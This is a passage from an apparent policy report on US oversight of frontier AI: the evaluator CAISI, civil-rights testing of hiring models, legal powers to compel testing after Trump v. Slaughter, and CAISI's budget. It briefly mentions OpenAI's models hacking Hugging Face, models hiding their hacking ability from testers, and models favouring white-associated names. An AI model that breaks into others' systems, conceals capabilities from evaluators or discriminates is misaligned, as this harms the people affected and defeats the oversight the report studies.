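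Evaluators inside a company could see things that CAISI rarely sees. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent can make a huge mistake along the way and still book the right flight, and only someone who reads the full sequence of steps will notice. An embedded evaluator could read those steps as they happen, including those taken by research models that the company never sells.

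| Check | CAISI, late 2026 | Crash investigators | Evaluator working with a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing and dismissing the head | The administration, without a fixed term | President and Senate; dismissal only for cause | Its own board, but the developer can stop using it |
| Choosing what to test | Staff, within the administration's priorities | Partly fixed by law | Usually negotiated with the developer |
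| Access | Developer's consent, except for open models | Legal right | Developer's consent |
| Editing | Commerce, and perhaps the White House | The board | Depends on the contract |
| Publication | Restricted by White House officials since June | Required by law | Depends on the contract |

Private evaluators are better protected from the president than CAISI is, which is an advantage after 2026, but they depend more on the developers. The Associated Press points out that developers can limit evaluators' access and do without their work. METR publishes findings despite its ties to the developers, and Hatheway adds that organisations without such ties often can't get full access to models and training data. An evaluator that criticises a developer too sharply could lose that access, and other evaluators would notice.

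Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology group, asks what role is left for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators. One possible role is to choose the evaluator and guarantee its access, even if the company pays. There is good evidence that who chooses the evaluator matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

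AI evaluations would be harder to check than measurements of factory emissions. A second team can measure a chimney's smoke again in an afternoon, but repeating a model evaluation requires the same access, the same model version and people with the same rare skills. Very few firms could be assigned to do this work. Still, assigning evaluators at random would prevent developers from dropping one for being strict, and the government could have CAISI's staff repeat a sample of the tests.

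## What happens to civil rights under each arrangement

None of the benchmarks in CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 measured whether the model would rank job applicants differently because of their race, or whether it could work out someone's religion from their browsing history. Some civil-rights advocates expect this gap to persist under any office whose main concern is security or competitiveness.

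Such an office would probably list civil-rights work among its duties but do it last. Suppose a developer lends the government a new model for 30 days. The testers start with hacking and biological weapons, because a mistake there could be disastrous within weeks. If those tests overrun, the testers skip the fairness tests, and the same thing happens with the next model. The work gets dropped without anyone having to make or defend that decision. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of agencies with several tasks predicts this neglect.

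### Testing a hiring model

Suppose an employer uses an AI model to choose whom to interview. Of 200 men and 200 women who apply, it picks 100 men and 60 women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives

0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This model falls well short of that guideline, which it would have met only by picking at least 80 women.

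A low ratio can occur by chance. If ten men and ten women had applied and the model had picked five men and three women, the ratio would also be 0.6, but a gap of two people often occurs by chance. With 200 people in each group, a model that treated men and women alike would produce a ratio this low less than once in 10,000 tries.

The tester then looks for the cause. Perhaps the model gives lower scores to anyone with a gap in their work history, which affects more women because more of them take time off to raise children. If the tester makes the model ignore such gaps and the women's rate rises to 42%, the ratio becomes 0.84. The employer then has to ask whether the gaps predicted job performance. Courts follow roughly the same steps under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work. They ask whether a particular practice caused the disparity,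 whether it is related to the job, and whether the employer refused an equally good alternative with less disparity.

A frontier model is harder to test because it has no applicants until someone builds a hiring tool on it. Researchers can instead change the names on otherwise identical CVs. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington did this with three language models in 2024, and the models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests. An employer can't predict from this result what its own tool will do, since that also depends on the job, the instructions and who applies.

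Privacy tests measure what a model can infer about people. Matthew Guariglia (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gives the example of a language model that could link someone to a particular mosque from their visits to its website, their reactions to its social media posts and their phone's location during services. A tester could write records for invented people, leave out their religion, and count how often the model guesses it and how often it declines to.

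Due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes something away, depends only partly on the model. A tester can measure how often a model wrongly flags benefit claims as fraud, but whether claimants learn why they were flagged and can appeal depends on the office using the model.

### Whether the four-fifths guideline still applies

The guideline, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, still applied to private employers in December 2026, though probably not for much longer. One of those agencies, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces Title VII. Its *Title VII and AI* (May 2023) explained how the law applied to AI hiring tools. The EEOC took this guidance off its website in January 2025.

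The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went much further on 9 June 2026. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional, because an employer who can be liable for unequal results alone will start choosing people by race to avoid lawsuits. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that discarding the results was discrimination. In the office's view, an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

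This argument is serious as it applies to liability but weaker as a case against measurement. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) points out that a large gap an employer can't explain may also be evidence of intentional discrimination, so an official who accepts the opinion still has a reason to calculate the ratio.

On 16 October the EEOC sent the White House a final rule withdrawing its guidance on adverse impact, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The EEOC planned to publish the rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027. The Labor Department and the federal personnel office have already removed their versions.

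Congress wrote liability for unequal effects into Title VII in 1991, and the EEOC can't repeal it. Workers can still sue, and courts may find the old guideline persuasive. But a federal tester who got a ratio of 0.6 would no longer have an official benchmark to compare it with.

### How fairness slipped down the list

Technical institutes were the first to drop fairness as a priority. When the US institute began recruiting outside partners in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), its stated aim was safe and trustworthy AI. The list of skills it wanted, which the American Economic Association passed on to economists, included responsible AI, AI fairness and socio-technical methods.

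The founding workshop took place that November. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025), who works at the research institute Data & Society, recalls that NIST proposed a working group on society and technology. She asked for civil-society concerns to be part of every group's work, because discrimination can appear in any kind of evaluation. She says that NIST never addressed the point and that the society group became one on safety and security. This is one participant's account, but it describes events under President Biden, whose executive order had asked for work on bias.

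The Trump administration then removed fairness openly. In March 2025 Wired reported on a new agreement that NIST had sent to the institute's research partners. According to the report, carried in EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected and asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST removed safety and fairness together, so in this case safety specialists weren't the ones pushing fairness aside.

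According to Mondaq, the administration's AI Action Plan that July told Commerce to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The 2023 version includes a recommendation that organisations prioritise diversity and inclusion when they staff and manage their risk work, and deleting that would not change the advice on testing. But the framework also lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The plan's wording doesn't clearly require removing that too, but doing so would take away an important reason for companies to measure disparities.

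On the same day, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that allows agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. This calls for a kind of bias testing, but the order addresses the opinions in a model's answers. A model could discuss every political question neutrally and still select 50% of male candidates and 30% of female candidates.

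UK AISI stopped working on bias and on disinformation spread by AI when it changed its name in February 2025, according to Fortune (2025). It was in a science ministry at the time, under a Labour government that had no objection to anti-discrimination law. Putting oversight in a technical agency therefore doesn't protect fairness work from a minister who decides that it isn't a priority.

Some of the work continues. NIST relaunched its consortium in May 2026 with six task groups, and FedScoop reports that one covers bias and the limitations of generative tools. ANSI (2026), the American standards body, notes that any organisation with relevant technical skills can apply, on a first-come, first-served basis, so a civil-rights group with a good statistician could presumably join. But, roughly as the advocates predicted, the aims NIST lists for the consortium now include investment, security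 and "economically beneficial adoption", with no mention of rights.

### Rights work in other offices

CAISI at least has the skills to run fairness tests if told to. An economic-security office would have less reason to ask for them, and its own tools can cause discrimination. Export rules depend on nationality, and Commerce's June letter to Anthropic covered the company's foreign employees. Employers sometimes overreact to such rules. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle claims that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens who were eligible for the jobs. If Commerce supervised frontier AI, someone would have to check the effects of its orders as well as the models.

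Security departments have a more direct conflict of interest, because they want to use the technology. When the War Department pressed Anthropic to lift its limits on military use, a coalition of civil-rights groups objected in The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates Decry Department of Defense’s Power Grab* (2026), worried about mass domestic surveillance, particularly of communities that the police have historically targeted. The safeguard in dispute was Anthropic's terms of use, which the company could have given up. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would examine new models, and an intelligence agency might well find it useful if a model can identify who attends a mosque.

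The Justice Department enforces civil-rights law, but its new AI unit is instead meant to ensure that AI is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", according to *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026). The employer in the hiring example may have bought its model in good faith, in which case the unit would have no bad actor to pursue.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has to cover civil liberties in its February report, according to Hindustan Times. Trump said in his announcement, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, that the task force would coordinate the government's engagement with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists AI companies and infrastructure providers. Civil-liberties advocates aren't named,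 though they could count as public interest groups. It is unclear whether the task force has met any.

Consulting civil-rights groups may achieve little if officials have already chosen the question. In autumn 2025 the White House science office asked the public which regulations might be hindering the use of AI. Khosla, Fisher and Randolph (2025) report in *OSTP’s Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI* that a coalition of civil-rights groups replied by warning of discrimination in housing and lending. The groups could comment, but their warning was of little use to officials who wanted a list of rules to remove.

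A consumer-protection authority has the best civil rights record of the candidates. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. But the FTC can bring such a case only after it learns of the harm, and its present leaders follow the president's policy on AI.

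### Leaving bias to the civil-rights agencies

There is a good case for keeping discrimination testing out of a frontier AI office. Someone who can tell whether a model is hiding its hacking ability may know nothing about employment law. Discrimination also depends heavily on how an employer uses a model. The same model could pass a discrimination test when used to hire nurses and fail when used to hire engineers. The data that would show this belongs to the employer, and the EEOC can demand it but CAISI can't.

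A narrow remit might also help the testers do their main job. Carrigan found that agencies with more programmes tend to perform worse, and the Great American draft already gives CAISI's director 27 duties. Fairness is also politically divisive, so an institute that works on it may lose support for its work on biological weapons whenever the government changes.

The weakness of this division is that thousands of employers may use tools built on the same model. If the model is biased against some names, the EEOC could investigate employers one at a time for years without finding the common cause. An evaluator with access to the model could find it in a few days. So the evaluator should do some of the testing, even if enforcing the law is another agency's job.

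A bigger problem is that the agencies meant to do the rest have been giving up the relevant work. Trump removed two Democratic commissioners from the EEOC soon after taking office, which left it unable to make major decisions for much of 2025, according to *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority* (Today's General Counsel). In April 2025 he ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability, or liability for unequal effects. *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Paretti, 2025) describes an internal memo instructing EEOC staff to close almost all cases based only on that theory by the end of September.

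This matters more for discrimination by AI than for most other kinds. An investigator may find an email that reveals a human manager's prejudice, but a model has no intentions to prove and its designers may not have meant to discriminate, so the unequal result is often the only evidence.

The EEOC still brings cases. Littler Mendelson's *Littler’s Annual Report On EEOC Developments* (2026) counts about 109 lawsuits in the year to September 2026, compared with a ten-year average of 140. The agency's published priorities now include discrimination that results from diversity programmes and bias against American workers. The number of lawsuits was already falling, so the new priorities can't explain the whole decline.

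The EEOC also plans to stop collecting data on the race and sex of employees, which private employers with at least 100 workers have reported every year for nearly six decades. Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) reports that a final rule ending this requirement went to the White House on 9 November, and that the EEOC never opened the 2026 filing window. The EEOC estimates that the reports cost employers about $273 million a year. They don't cover applicants, so they can't directly reveal a biased hiring tool, but investigators can use them to decide which employers to look at first.

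Supporters of these changes would say that an elected president is enforcing equal treatment as he understands it, which is a fair reply to the charge of neglect. This reply also weakens the argument for moving the work to CAISI, because CAISI's staff answer to the same president.

For now, private lawsuits and the states are the main alternatives. One man sued Workday, saying its screening software had rejected him because of his age, and in May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let him invite other older applicants to join the case. The National Law Review reports that 14 state attorneys general have issued joint guidance saying that liability for unequal effects still applies. New Jersey's rules on unequal effects cover automated hiring tools, and Illinois has banned the use of AI with a discriminatory effect. None of these states has CAISI's access to unreleased models.

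### Remedies

The simplest remedy would be for Congress to require whichever office tests frontier models to test them for discrimination and invasions of privacy as well. The office would probably give a general duty low priority, for the same reasons it might neglect civil rights without one. The duty would be harder to neglect if Congress specified the tests, gave them their own budget and required the office to run them on every model it examines.

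Another option is to include rights groups in the discussions. Oduro was included in the founding workshop, and it didn't change the outcome. The fish and wildlife agencies that advised on dam licences did better, because the energy commission had to publish its reasons for rejecting their recommendations. Being included would help rights groups much more if they had the same right to a written answer when their recommendations were rejected.

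Congress could also create a temporary panel. A Senate bill, the *Assuring Safe, Secure, Ethical, and Stable Systems for AI Act*, would have the president appoint a task force on AI's effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. In The Hill's *Caution ahead*, members of a national-security commission on AI and of the government's privacy board supported creating such a task force. Their support shows that security experts can take rights seriously, but a panel that reports once can't test models released after it closes.

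A separate rights office with access to the evidence would last longer. Article 77 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closest to this. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can demand the documents the Act requires for high-risk AI systems such as hiring tools. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether someone broke the law, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test and can take part in it. They don't get open access to models, and the article covers particular high-risk uses rather than frontier models in general.

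This arrangement handles the difference in skills well, because the equality commission decides what to ask and engineers elsewhere run the test. An American version could let the EEOC request tests from CAISI. The EEOC would be unlikely to request them now, so state attorneys general should have the same right. Congress would need to write an exception to the clause in both main House texts that stops states from using CAISI's information to regulate developers.

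A rights office also needs some protection from the president. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it with too few members to do most of its work.

Publication duties depend less on any official's goodwill. The testing office could publish selection rates for each group alongside its other results, and these numbers would rarely help an attacker. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent audit and publish similar figures. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found only 18 published audits. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their tools, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the others were breaking it. A federal version would work better if the regulator decided which tools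 were covered.

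## Legal authority and budget

A law that required CAISI to publish discrimination tests would also have to give it funding for the tests and a way to obtain the models. Only Congress can provide these. The system the White House built in 2026 without new legislation works as long as developers cooperate.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is an instruction to the government's own staff. A president can use one to set priorities, move work between offices, create a task force, cancel a predecessor's orders or tell departments to use powers that Congress has already given them. But a president can't impose a new duty on a private company unless the Constitution or a statute allows it. In 1952 President Truman ordered the government to take over the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do it.

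As is usual for executive orders, agencies carry out Trump's 2 June order on frontier models "subject to the availability of appropriations", and nobody can sue to enforce it, according to the text in the Federal Register. The order includes protections for developers' secrets, but if an official leaked a model, the developer would have to rely on other laws. The September order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" covers websites, letters and other "non-statutory documents", according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Trump could therefore rename CAISI within days, but he couldn't give it the power to demand a model.

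Fines, licences and a general power to shut down AI systems also need a statute. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill, introduced after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". Without such a law, a president who wanted to stop a model would have to find an existing statute that covered it, as the Commerce Department did with export controls.

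### A developer refuses a test

Suppose a developer has a new model that seems able to break into well-defended networks. CAISI asks for a copy with weakened safeguards. The developer refuses and plans to release the model next month.

CAISI can't compel companies to take part, because its agreements and the pre-release review under the June executive order are both voluntary. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that the review might be close to mandatory in practice, since a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and attract national-security scrutiny. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes the framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. The administration still hadn't published the framework in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was unclear which models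 the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. A company might therefore have to decide whether to refuse without knowing the rules.

The Commerce Department could send another letter like the one in June, which gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Export law doesn't require a developer to hand anything over, but the government can offer to lift the export restriction in return for a test. Anthropic couldn't quickly check its users' nationality in June, but a developer that could might keep selling to Americans and never submit its model for testing.

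The FTC could demand records, and perhaps the model itself, if it suspected unfair or deceptive conduct, but it would have to ask a judge to enforce the demand if the company resisted. The Justice Department could get a search warrant within days, but only with evidence of a crime, and declining a voluntary test would not qualify.

| Who asks | Legal basis | What it could get | Speed | How the developer can resist |
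|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Voluntary agreement | What the developer offers | Depends on negotiation | Say no |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Voluntary framework | What the developer offers, for up to 30 days | Depends on negotiation | Say no |
| Commerce's export-control bureau | Export law | A halt to foreign access, which it could trade for a test | 90 minutes in June | Sue on narrow grounds |
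| The president, through an agency | Defense Production Act, if in force | Information, and arguably an inspection | Weeks; months if contested | Oppose enforcement in court |
| FTC | Consumer-protection law | Evidence of a suspected violation | Weeks; months if contested | Ask the FTC to withdraw the demand, then oppose it in court |
| Justice Department | Criminal law | Evidence of a suspected crime | Days with a warrant | Challenge the search in court |
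| Super Intelligence Force | None | What the developer offers | A phone call | Say no |

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the most plausible existing basis for an order to hand over a model, though not a strong one. Congress passed it in 1950 so that the president could direct industry towards military needs. Section 705 lets the president demand information, inspect property and take sworn testimony to carry out the Act.

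President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order AI companies to report their safety tests to the government, a requirement that took effect in January 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The companies had to describe tests they had run themselves, but they didn't have to give officials a model. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring regular reports, but it hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order.

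A bolder president could argue that a model is property and that testing it is a kind of inspection. The developer would reply that Congress meant the power for surveys of industry. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* describes these surveys as assessments that draw attention to possible declines in manufacturing capability, which is very different from testing whether a model can hack a bank. If the developer ignored a subpoena, the government would have to go to court. Wilful refusal carries a maximum fine of $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the risk of prison seriously.

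The president could also use the Act to put a government order ahead of a company's other orders. The War Department might place such an order for the model. But a company can turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, and the developer could say it has never sold a version with weakened safeguards. The government also can't use the Act to take the model, because Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

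An official would first have to check whether section 705 was still in force. Congress has to keep renewing most of the Act, and those parts lapsed as recently as autumn 2025. The extension described in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) ran only to 30 September 2026. The service's 2025 report of the same title lists four sections that don't expire, including the one on voluntary agreements between companies but not section 705. Without a further renewal, the government could still help AI laboratories coordinate but couldn't use the Act to demand information from them.

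A bill to modernise the Defense Production Act passed the House Financial Services Committee 41–0 in April. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, the bill would let more officials collect information, including about agencies' strategies for using the Act. The bill wouldn't settle whether "information" includes a working AI model.

### What a testing law would have to survive

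Congress could avoid most of these problems by making the test a condition of release, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would. If a developer refused the test, it would then lose more than the government would.

The closest Supreme Court case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). The Court held that a company's trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. But it found no taking where Monsanto had submitted data in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide and already knew how the government could use the data. A developer that handed over a model in exchange for permission to release it would be in a similar position.

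The argument is weaker for a model that a company uses only internally, because the company isn't asking for permission to sell it. Congress would need another justification, such as the risk that the model's agents would break into other people's systems. It might also have to let testers examine the model on the company's computers instead of taking a copy.

The developer would also need a chance to challenge a testing demand before being punished for refusing it. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that let police punish hotel owners for refusing to show their guest registers without first giving them a chance to take the demand to a neutral decision-maker. A testing law could give developers five working days to go to a judge, and could bar them from releasing the model in the meantime. That should be fast enough for a model that hasn't yet been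 released.

### Removal protection after Slaughter

For 90 years, Congress protected some regulators from the president by letting him dismiss their leaders only for stated reasons, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". This protection rested mainly on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner, over policy differences. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary and won. The Supreme Court reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so the president didn't need full control over it.

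On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, without giving any of the reasons set out in the statute. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, that everyone who uses this power does so on his behalf, and that he must therefore be able to dismiss them. Roberts treated the FTC's work of making binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies as executive. According to DLA Piper's (2026) summary of the opinion, he described *Humphrey's Executor* as an anomaly that later cases had already narrowed.

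The three dissenters replied that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. They also asked why the Federal Reserve should be exempt. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Fed's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new AI regulator would have no such tradition to justify the same protection.

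The ruling concerns only the FTC, but its reasoning covers almost any regulator. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties", and blocking the release of a model would clearly do that. Congress could still create an AI commission with five expert members and its own staff, but the president could almost certainly dismiss any member who voted to delay an American model.

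### Independence for testers

The ruling leaves more room for an evaluator. Roberts accepted that some offices may have no executive power, though Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve, not ordinary agencies. He also wrote that Congress may set up "independent agencies to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*.

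The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, and the president can't dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. An AI testing office set up the same way could report its findings to Congress even if the White House objected. It couldn't block the release of an AI model, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

Such an office would also have to deal with developers that refuse to hand over their models. If Congress gave it a general power to demand models from companies, a court might decide that it was executing a mandate against private parties, which would put its independence at risk. Its investigators could instead rely on a committee's subpoenas, but these are slow to enforce. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, faces a similar question. It writes no rules, but it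 can compel companies to give evidence, so its members' protection from removal is now doubtful.

Congress could instead protect a lower-ranking official from dismissal. If it let the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's director, the director would probably count as an "inferior officer", someone whom a superior supervises. The Supreme Court has twice upheld limits on dismissing such officers. But *Slaughter* left open whether these limits survive and whether the president could dismiss such an officer directly, so a bill that relied on this protection alone would be risky.

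### White House review and the courts

Even before *Slaughter*, Trump had increased White House control over independent agencies. His February 2025 order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, requires them to send significant draft rules to the White House for review. It also lets the president's budget office adjust their spending and makes the president's and Attorney General's readings of the law binding on their staff. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. A later president could revoke it, but an AI commission created now would have to clear its safety rules with the same White House office that checks whether regulation holds back growth.

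The Supreme Court also limited regulators in *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended the courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials* places *Slaughter* in this line of decisions constraining regulators, along with one that curbed their use of in-house judges. *Loper Bright* began when herring fishermen objected to paying for the monitors the government put on their boats, estimated to cost up to about $700 a day, because the law was unclear about who should pay. Developers could raise the same objection to paying for auditors unless Congress specified who pays, as the Great American draft does.

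Technical regulation is still possible after the decision, but careful drafting matters more. If a law banned "dangerous" models and said no more, judges would decide what the word meant. If the law instead told the agency to set the threshold at which a model's hacking ability requires extra safeguards, judges would check that the agency had stayed within that task and given good reasons, but would still normally respect its findings about what the model can do.

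*Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from that law. A new safety regulator would therefore face closer review in court than Commerce did when it decided that using a model remotely was an export.

### Protections that remain

Congress can still protect an AI agency in several ways, though none stops a president from dismissing its head.

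- **Fixed terms** make a dismissal look unusual, but no more than that. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, and Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his.
- **Senate confirmation** lets senators question a replacement and refuse an unsuitable one. A president can often fill the gap with an acting official in the meantime.
- **Voting rules** can require a minimum number of members, or a vote from the minority party, before a commission acts. As the Congressional Research Service points out, this can slow the agency or stop it from acting. A president who wants it to do nothing can simply dismiss enough members, as the employment commission's experience in 2025 suggests.
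- **Notice of a dismissal** gives Congress time to object if the president follows the law. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, who investigate departments from within, without the 30 days' notice that Congress requires. A judge found this unlawful but didn't give them their jobs back.
- **Publication duties and reports to Congress** don't depend on who runs the agency.

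Publication duties are probably the most useful of these. In March 2025 the White House budget office took down a website where the law required it to post its spending instructions to agencies. Two watchdog groups sued, and the site was back by August. A law could require CAISI to publish a summary of every test within 60 days, with a secret annex for Congress where necessary. The summary would come too late to affect an urgent release, but officials would know it was coming. A duty to report to Congress is weaker because courts rarely enforce it, so a committee has to pursue missing reports itself.

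Separate funding can protect an agency from Congress, but the agency's own head may still turn the money down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than from yearly votes in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, Trump's acting director told the Fed that the bureau didn't need any more money for the next quarter.

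### What an unconfirmed adviser can't do

The Constitution requires anyone who holds a continuing post with significant legal authority to be a properly appointed officer. Senior officers need Senate confirmation, but Congress can let the president, a court or a department head appoint junior ones. A White House aide without such an appointment can advise the president and pass on his instructions, but can't issue an export licence, adopt a regulation or order a company to give evidence. Howard Lutnick therefore had to send the June letter to Anthropic, whoever made the decision.

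Jay Clayton and the three vice chairs of the Super Intelligence Force hold posts that require Senate confirmation, but each has only the powers of his own office. Clayton's confirmation as intelligence director doesn't let him demand a model from OpenAI.

Advisers who don't need Senate confirmation are also harder to hold accountable. Presidents of both parties have resisted letting close aides testify to Congress, and the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover the president's immediate staff. If an adviser persuades a department to block a model, the public may see only the department's letter.

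### CAISI's four budget figures

Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $100 million a year because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Yearly appropriation | Continues at this rate until 11 December |
| About $15 million | Appropriation plus half of a $10 million, two-year loan | Money available this year |
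| $20 million | Yearly amount in the *AI Security and Innovation Act* | Bill not yet law |
| $100 million | Amount in the Great American draft | Draft not yet law |

The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal technology. When the loan ends, CAISI's annual funding will fall by a third. The fund normally expects repayment, so CAISI might also have to use part of its later budgets to repay the loan.

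The two larger figures are authorisations. An authorisation sets up a programme and sets the amount Congress may spend on it. Only an appropriation provides the money, and Congress can appropriate less than it authorised, or nothing. In an extreme case, Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science since the 1970s, in 1995. It never repealed the law that created the office, which still exists in law but has no staff.

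Accounts differ slightly on why the committee's bill stops at $20 million. Transformer reports that a procedural rule kept lawmakers from exceeding a ceiling set by House appropriators, which blocked amendments before they were formally introduced. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte offered a $100 million amendment and withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. He may well have had both reasons. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the larger sum.

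The comparison with Britain also depends on which American figure one uses. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer puts UK AISI's budget at "almost six times" CAISI's $15 million, or a little under $90 million, so the two reports roughly agree on the British figure. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, so it has up to twice as much money per employee. Some of the difference presumably pays for computing and outside research.

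Even $100 million would be small compared with the export-control budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* describes a proposed bill that would give the Bureau of Industry and Security $414.2 million, about 41 times CAISI's present appropriation. The bureau does much more than restrict AI models, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in spending on AI. But the bureau has many more people than CAISI to carry out the work if the president wants action on a model within days.

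### Paying by yearly vote

Yearly appropriations make an agency accountable to elected politicians and keep its funding independent of the developers. But they also let everyone who handles the budget reward or punish the agency. CAISI depends on the White House budget office, the Commerce Department, NIST and the appropriations committees. Any of them could punish it for a finding without objecting openly, simply by leaving its budget unchanged. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, while models became more numerous and capable.

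An uncertain budget can harm an agency as much as a small one, because it is hard to persuade someone to leave a laboratory for a two-year government job when the office can't be sure of its funding for the next two months. Congress has been funding agencies at 2026 levels under a temporary law that expires on 11 December (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reported in late October that the House had passed only three of the twelve yearly spending bills and that a partial shutdown was possible.

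Federal pay makes hiring harder because the ordinary scale stops just under $200,000, while senior researchers at frontier laboratories can earn several times that, including shares. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more elsewhere.

If CAISI spent $7.5 million of its $10 million budget on 30 specialists, at $250,000 each including benefits, it would have $2.5 million left for computing, security and everything else. If it doubled their pay, the same $7.5 million would cover only 15 specialists. The House bills would exempt CAISI from the usual pay rules, but the exemption is of limited use without a larger budget. With $100 million, CAISI could pay 100 specialists $500,000 each and still have half the money left.

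### Charging the industry

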